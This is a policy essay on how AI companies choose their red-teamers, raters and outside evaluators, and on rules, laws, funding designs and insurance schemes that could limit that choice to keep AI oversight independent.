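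Choosing red-teamers takes both rules and judgement. A published trial task can identify people with basic skills, including those who have no contacts at the company. A formula that counted successful attacks would undervalue someone with a strange new idea, so the company should keep some places for people who impress an expert. The best person to choose them may be an engineer who will have to repair any faults the team misses, because that engineer has a personal reason to want a good team.

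No formula can yet rank outside evaluators reliably, because there are too few past cases. But rules can exclude evaluators who lack basic skills or have serious conflicts of interest, much as the navy's exam excluded officers who couldn't handle a ship. Somebody still has to choose among the rest. That person should understand the work and have nothing to gain from a lenient report, so the company under review shouldn't choose. The company could still share what it knows about an evaluator's earlier work, although it may have its own reasons for praising or criticising that evaluator.

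If nobody suitable is available to choose the evaluator, a lottery among the qualified candidates would be safer than letting a company choose when it strongly prefers leniency. But if the company sincerely wanted the best evaluator, a lottery would waste useful information, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind of company they are dealing with.

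## Which rules could limit the power to choose AI overseers?

A company will ask to choose its own evaluator whether it wants the best one or the mildest one, so a useful rule has to work without anyone knowing which it wants. It also has to cover several of the six selection powers, because a company that loses one can still use the others.

### A rule for each power

Published criteria and an open call limit the power to decide who is admitted. A data-work firm could publish the pass mark for its test and how many of the questions are matters of opinion. A developer could recruit red-teamers through a trial task open to anyone.

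Limiting the power to score requires someone other than the chooser to judge the work. An outside referee could decide whether a red-teamer's attack counts, and outside specialists could settle the answers to factual gold questions. Company staff would still have to score how well raters apply the company's policy, because the staff decide what the policy means.

Random assignment within each speciality gives raters a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, so a manager can't spoil a rater's record by assigning them mostly hard ones. For outside evaluators, a random draw does little if the company can reject evaluators. Suppose eight organisations qualify and two are lenient. A draw picks a lenient one 25% of the time. If the company knows which evaluators are strict and may strike three names off the list before the draw, the chance rises to 40%. If it may strike six, a lenient evaluator is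 certain to be chosen. A company should therefore have to give a reason for any objection, and somebody else should check that reason.

Under pooled payment, companies pay fees into a fund that pays the evaluator, so the evaluator's income doesn't depend on a company's opinion of its work. The law has required American drug companies to help pay for the government's reviews of their products since 1992. It also requires public companies to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors. Meta chose a voluntary version for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends one. Meta therefore can't sack a member over an awkward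 ruling, but the Board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

Fixed terms limit a company's power to remove overseers, provided that the company doesn't decide what counts as cause for dismissal. Most data-work firms couldn't promise a rater two years of work, but they could give reasons for a dismissal and allow an appeal. Suppose 1,000 of a firm's 10,000 raters paste in chatbot answers, and reviewers catch 800 of them but also wrongly accuse 270 honest raters. If the firm drops everyone accused, about a quarter of the people it drops are innocent. If a second reviewer clears two-thirds of the wrongly accused raters and a tenth of the accused cheats, the innocent share falls to about 11%. The firm could show the rater the suspicious passages without publishing the signs it looks for, and ask a reviewer who hadn't seen the first verdict to judge the rater's reply.

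Evaluators need one rule that protects their access to evidence and another that protects their ability to report it. In Michigan, state auditors had trouble examining the software behind unemployment benefits because the agency that used it relied on an outside developer for the data. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitration authority make binding decisions in access disputes. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records. The AI Evaluator Forum wants redactions from published findings to have a time limit and to protect only a few interests, such as security, intellectual property and privacy.

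| Power | Raters and red-teamers | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Published pass marks and open trial tasks | Published standards and an open call |
| Score | Outsiders settle factual answers and disputed attacks | An outside body runs tests with known answers |
| Assign | Random allocation within each speciality | A draw or rotation among qualified organisations |
| Pay or renew | Published rates, including for waiting time | A compulsory fund and fixed terms |
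| Remove | Reasons and a second reviewer | Stated causes, with an outsider as judge |
| Control access and publication | Freedom to describe pay and scoring rules | Arbitration over access, and narrow, temporary redactions |

The rules for evaluators are more expensive, and applying all of them to raters would make little sense because developers already have good reason to choose raters well. Raters mostly need protection from arbitrary treatment and from tests that reward them for sharing the company's opinions, which cheap rules can provide.

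### A design that takes the choice away

Kalkar and colleagues have developed the most complete set of rules for evaluators. They write about independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government or another authority approves to check AI systems against set standards. Their main principle is that no institution should both make a rule and check its own use of it.

A designation body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and for what kind of work. It would inspect a mix of random, high-stakes and disputed assessments, much as the PCAOB inspects audits, and could withdraw its approval. A fund administrator would collect the companies' fees and pay the IVOs. An allocation committee would oversee assignments, and its members would serve fixed terms and disclose conflicts of interest. Neither companies nor IVOs would help govern the fund.

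The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that spending. IVOs couldn't earn more for a favourable result or for finding more faults, which should discourage both leniency and exaggeration. They also couldn't sell a company advice on fixing the problems they had found.

The design leaves open whether the committee would choose among qualified IVOs by "transparent rotation or competitive selection". Competition lets the committee choose the strongest proposal but also gives it discretion. Rotation removes most of that discretion, but a company that knows the order could time a release to get the evaluator it likes. A random draw would avoid both problems, though it would sometimes pass over the best proposal.

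The fund administrator would also be part of the designation body, although it would have separate governors. If the same people influenced both, an IVO that annoyed them could lose its assignments as well as its approval.

### One assessment, done both ways

Suppose a company has almost finished a new model and needs to know whether the model could help someone attack an electricity network. Under current practice, the company's head of safety contacts two evaluators who have worked there before. One is busy, and the other accepts six weeks of access to a single version of the model. The company approves each member of the evaluator's team.

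The evaluator finds that the model breaks into a practice network in 9 of 40 attempts. When the evaluator asks for records of the company's own tests, it gets a summary. The company reads the draft, suggests gentler wording in two places and removes the details of the attacks, which it considers confidential. The evaluator publishes the result and says that it couldn't see the original records. Everyone involved may have acted honestly, but the evaluator also hopes to be invited to test the next model.

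Under the design by Kalkar and colleagues, the same assessment might go as follows. The timings are invented.

1. In weeks 1 to 4, the fund administrator publishes a request for proposals. The company's engineers explain the system but have no vote.
2. In weeks 5 and 6, five IVOs submit plans that specify the model version, the tests and the evidence they need. The committee rejects one for weak security and another for lack of expertise. It compares the cost of the remaining three and chooses one by rotation.
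3. In week 7, the company objects that a member of the team worked for it until the spring, and the IVO replaces that person. The company also complains that the IVO is known for alarming reports. The committee rejects this complaint, because a company may challenge an assignment only over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications.
4. In weeks 8 and 9, the company offers a summary of its internal tests. The arbitration authority rules that the IVO needs the originals and may read them in a secure room.
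5. In weeks 10 to 15, the IVO carries out its plan and reports any unplanned discoveries separately. The fund pays it at agreed milestones without seeing the findings.
6. In weeks 16 and 17, the company replies in writing and fixes one fault, and the IVO tests the model again. The designation body receives the full report. The public receives a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits.

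The second process takes 17 weeks, but Kalkar and colleagues report that leading labs release a new model about every two months. If the committee issued a separate call for each model, the evaluators would always be behind. If it instead assigned an IVO for two or three years, the first nine weeks would happen only once, leaving about eight weeks for each model.

Readers might also learn less than they do now. METR publishes long reports that explain its reasoning, even when companies redact some of the evidence. Under the new design, most people would see only a formal statement and anonymous trends across many assessments. Independent scientists couldn't check the evidence, though the designation body could. Publishing a redacted version of the full report would fix this without letting the company choose its evaluator again.

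### Conditions that leave the choice with the company

Brundage and colleagues propose smaller changes. They want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies' money, but don't choose a method in their main recommendations.

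Under the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, a company would still pick its evaluators, but they couldn't have other significant business with it. Accenture would seem to fail that test because it has large commercial ties to Anthropic. The forum published its letter on 18 September 2026, the same day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture.

The letter also asks companies to admit several evaluators with different viewpoints and to let them say where they disagree. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, work out the effect for AI systems that audit other AI systems, and the same arithmetic applies to people. If two evaluators each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

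$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Two evaluators who each miss 20% of faults will both miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 12% if the correlation is 0.5. Adding more evaluators of the same kind soon stops helping. A group of *n* is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators, which never exceeds two when ρ is 0.5. A company that invites four organisations whose staff trained together and use the same methods may therefore get fewer than two independent opinions.

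Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by another team in the same organisation, then by a separate organisation that the company pays. The top grade requires somebody else to appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have an enforceable right of access. Each audit is graded on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor relies on the same AI components as the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest of these three grades becomes the audit's overall grade, so an audit that relies on logs the company could have edited gets a low grade even if the evaluator is fully independent.

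### What the laws say about choosing

Under most current laws and pending bills, developers still choose their own evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, open for signature since 2025, asks signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A signatory may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. It also asks companies to publish the criteria they use to give evaluators access after release.

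The EU's AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient or when it suspects a systemic risk, and it can fine a developer that refuses them access. This power is for investigations, not routine checks on every model.

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the results. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a large commercial partnership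 would count.

An Illinois developer picks the auditor, pays it and may replace it the next year without explanation. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed a safety framework that the developer wrote, so a company that promises little will find it easier to comply. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the report, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. State officials normally receive the redacted version.

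A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. The state may also divide its administrative costs among the large developers. A similar levy could pay auditors, but the current fees cover only the government's own work.

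California's SB 813 governs which groups may call themselves independent verification organizations. The legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill became law on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes it as having failed. An early version would have let the state's attorney general approve private certifiers and required courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, but legislators dropped that presumption.

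The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses. No company has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency.

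*An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) sets up a pilot program for IVOs. Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and a public policy institute will evaluate the pilot, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A company that passes an IVO's checks can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also a reason to prefer the IVO that is easiest to satisfy.

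In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. AI Frontiers expects developers to choose and pay these IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues note that an earlier discussion draft of the bill would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would have made it less risky for an IVO to write a careless or lenient report.

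Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licensing, no public body would screen evaluators in advance. In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require outside testing and embedded evaluators. Such a law could still let companies choose their evaluators unless it gave that power to someone else.

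| Law or proposal | Must a company use an evaluator? | Who approves evaluators? | Who picks one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories must, with exceptions | No separate body | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, yearly from 2028 | No separate body | Developer |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Consumer protection department | Usually the company, from the approved list |
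| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | Company |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | The largest developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce | Developer, from the licensed list |
| Kalkar and colleagues' design | Yes, for high-risk uses set by law | Designation body | Fund administrator, with an allocation committee |

Licensing keeps out the least competent evaluators, and a ban on results-based pay stops the most blatant deals. But the company can still choose the most lenient evaluator that qualifies. A law like Illinois's may make it try harder to do so, because it must publish the report. Governments did something similar when they could no longer give central banks orders but could still appoint the governor.

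### Letting insurers choose

AI Frontiers instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to hire strict evaluators. Suppose an insurer covers a company for $1 billion and has a 0.5% chance each year of paying the full amount. Its expected cost is $5 million a year. If a lenient assessment convinces the insurer that the chance is only 0.2%, it may charge about $2 million and lose $3 million a year on average.

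Insurers have improved safety in other industries. The Institute for Law and AI notes that insurers gain customers by lowering risks and premiums, and save money when policyholders have fewer accidents. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

A developer would choose its own insurer, so it could still shop around. The cheapest quote would tend to come from the insurer that most underestimated the risk. Unlike a lenient evaluator, that insurer would eventually lose money, so insurers have good reason to correct their mistakes.

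Insurance is less suitable for the gravest risks, partly because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. With cover of $1 billion, an insurer loses as much from a $1 billion accident as from a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. Trout (2024) suggests that the government cover disasters through a compulsory scheme and charge each large developer according to its risk. This would let the government reward safer companies directly, but someone would have to measure the risk. As Trout concedes, even a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe.

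The second problem is that insurers know too little to set a price. They can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that several large insurers, including AIG, have already asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes.

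Insurance would work best for common, moderate harms, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad financial advice, because insurers would soon have enough claims to learn from. For rarer risks, they would depend on evaluators as much as everyone else does. A law could still require developers to show insurers the evaluators' full reports, adding a reader who loses money if the reports are wrong.

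### Are there enough evaluators?

Independent assignment requires a long enough list of evaluators to draw from. If ten large developers each had six full-time embedded evaluators, they would need 60 people, or 120 with two competing teams at each company. The field has a few hundred full-time staff, so this would be difficult but possible. There would not be enough people to place such evaluators in every school, hospital and employer that uses AI, which Kalkar and colleagues would eventually like to do for high-risk uses.

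Governments could start with the largest developers and widen the rules as the field grows. Kalkar et al. and Brundage et al. would both let small organisations form consortia when none has all the necessary skills. Money should be a smaller obstacle. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, 60 evaluators would cost $30 million a year, or $3 million for each of the ten companies. Anthropic expects to invest at least $200 million a year in evaluation with Accenture.

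Companies could also use a shortage of evaluators as an excuse. Under the European code, a company that finds no suitable evaluator may go ahead without one, although it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the company judges who is suitable, it can set its requirements so high that nobody meets them. A public body should therefore confirm that the search really failed.

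### Secrets and published criteria

Security is a stronger reason for companies to resist assigned evaluators. An invited team of six can learn how a leading model works, but a random draw might bring in a different six every time, which would expose the company's secrets to 48 outsiders after eight assessments. Longer assignments reduce that number. Evaluators can also protect those secrets by working in the company's offices, on its computers, without taking copies, as Illinois law allows.

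Kalkar and colleagues would have the designation body, or a contractor it hires, run the security checks, so the company wouldn't need to approve individuals. An evaluator that leaked secrets could lose its approval and face legal action. Leaks would still be possible, but a company couldn't use a security check to exclude a critic.

Another risk of publishing criteria is that organisations can meet them without having the quality they are meant to measure. An organisation might hire three people with impressive qualifications to win approval, then send trainees to do the work. Inspecting completed assessments would help catch this. The tests should stay secret until evaluators have finished using them, or developers could train their models to pass. Rule-makers can safely announce that evaluators will test for cyberattack skills without publishing the 40 practice networks used in the tests.

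### Newcomers

If a new system gives heavy weight to past assessments, the organisations that companies invited in 2025 and 2026 will keep their advantage. Suppose a fund assigns work at random, with each evaluator's chance proportional to the number of assessments it has already done. If an incumbent has done nine and a newcomer has done one, the newcomer has a 10% chance of getting the next assignment. Its expected share of the work will stay at 10% however good it is, because the rule depends only on experience.

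Kalkar and colleagues propose judging the quality of past work instead of the amount, and setting aside part of the fund for training and new entrants. A newcomer still needs a first assignment before anyone can judge its work. The committee could reserve one assignment in five for organisations with no record at a leading company, and pair each with an experienced evaluator. Newcomers could also prove themselves on tests with planted faults.

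### Capture of the licensing body

Taking the choice away from companies gives somebody else a lot of power. A body that approves evaluators can favour a friendly firm, exclude a school of thought or write standards that only the largest companies can afford to meet. Under California's law, companies might influence the standards through working groups, which the agency must set up with engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know which tests are practical and may expose their rivals' excuses, but they may all prefer standards that their own products already meet.

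Kalkar and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues both take the PCAOB as a model, but in 2018 prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees and partners at KPMG, one of the firms it inspects, over leaks about which audits it planned to examine. KPMG had hired one of the employees, who brought confidential information along. Waiting periods before such moves would make leaks less tempting, and a body that ran secret tests of AI evaluators would need them even more.

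Politicians can also put pressure on such a body. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the PCAOB's members, and a 2010 Supreme Court decision lets it dismiss them without cause. In 2021 the SEC removed the chairman and announced it would seek candidates for all five seats. An administration that wanted gentler AI evaluations, or harsher ones for a company it disliked, could replace AI overseers in a similar way.

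The industry can also stop a reform before it starts. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain complex securities, so that issuers could no longer pick their own. The final law instead required a study of the idea, and the SEC never created the board. AI companies that say they welcome independent evaluators may fight just as hard to keep the right to choose them.

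The licensing body would be harder to control if several appointers with different interests chose its members. For example, a state's governor, its legislature and a scientific academy might each appoint some of them for staggered terms. A law could also require the body to publish its reasons for every approval and refusal, and let rejected applicants appeal to a court. States may be better able than Congress to protect the members from dismissal, because the Supreme Court's 2026 decision concerned the president's power over federal agencies. But Congress can override state laws, and Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden some of them.
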